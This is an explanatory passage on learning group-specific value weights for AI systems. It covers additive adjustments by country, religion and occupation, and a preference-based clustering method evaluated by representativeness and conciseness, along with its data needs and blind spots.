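People also belong to several groups at once. With 50 countries, 10 religions and 20 occupations, there are 10,000 combinations, and most would contain too few people to learn from. Designers could instead learn one adjustment for each country, religion and occupation, and add together the ones that apply to a person. This requires only 80 adjustments per item, but it assumes that being a doctor changes a person's weights the same way in every country.

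An algorithm can find the groups instead. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, cluster people by their choices and learn one set of weights for each cluster, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) had done for one-off decisions. They judge the clusters by representativeness, the average share of a person's comparisons that their cluster's weights predict correctly, and conciseness, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. Adding clusters usually improves the fit to individuals but makes the clusters harder to tell apart, so the designers still have to decide how many to use.

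This method doesn't require information about anyone's family background or nationality, but it does require each newcomer's choices before it can assign them to a cluster, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs more data for new people than some rival methods. The clusters are also unlabeled, so one of them might consist almost entirely of a religious minority, and nobody would notice unless they checked. Because all the clusters share one grounding, the method could give Greeks and Callatiae different weights on respect for the dead, but it couldn't represent different ideas of what that respect requires.
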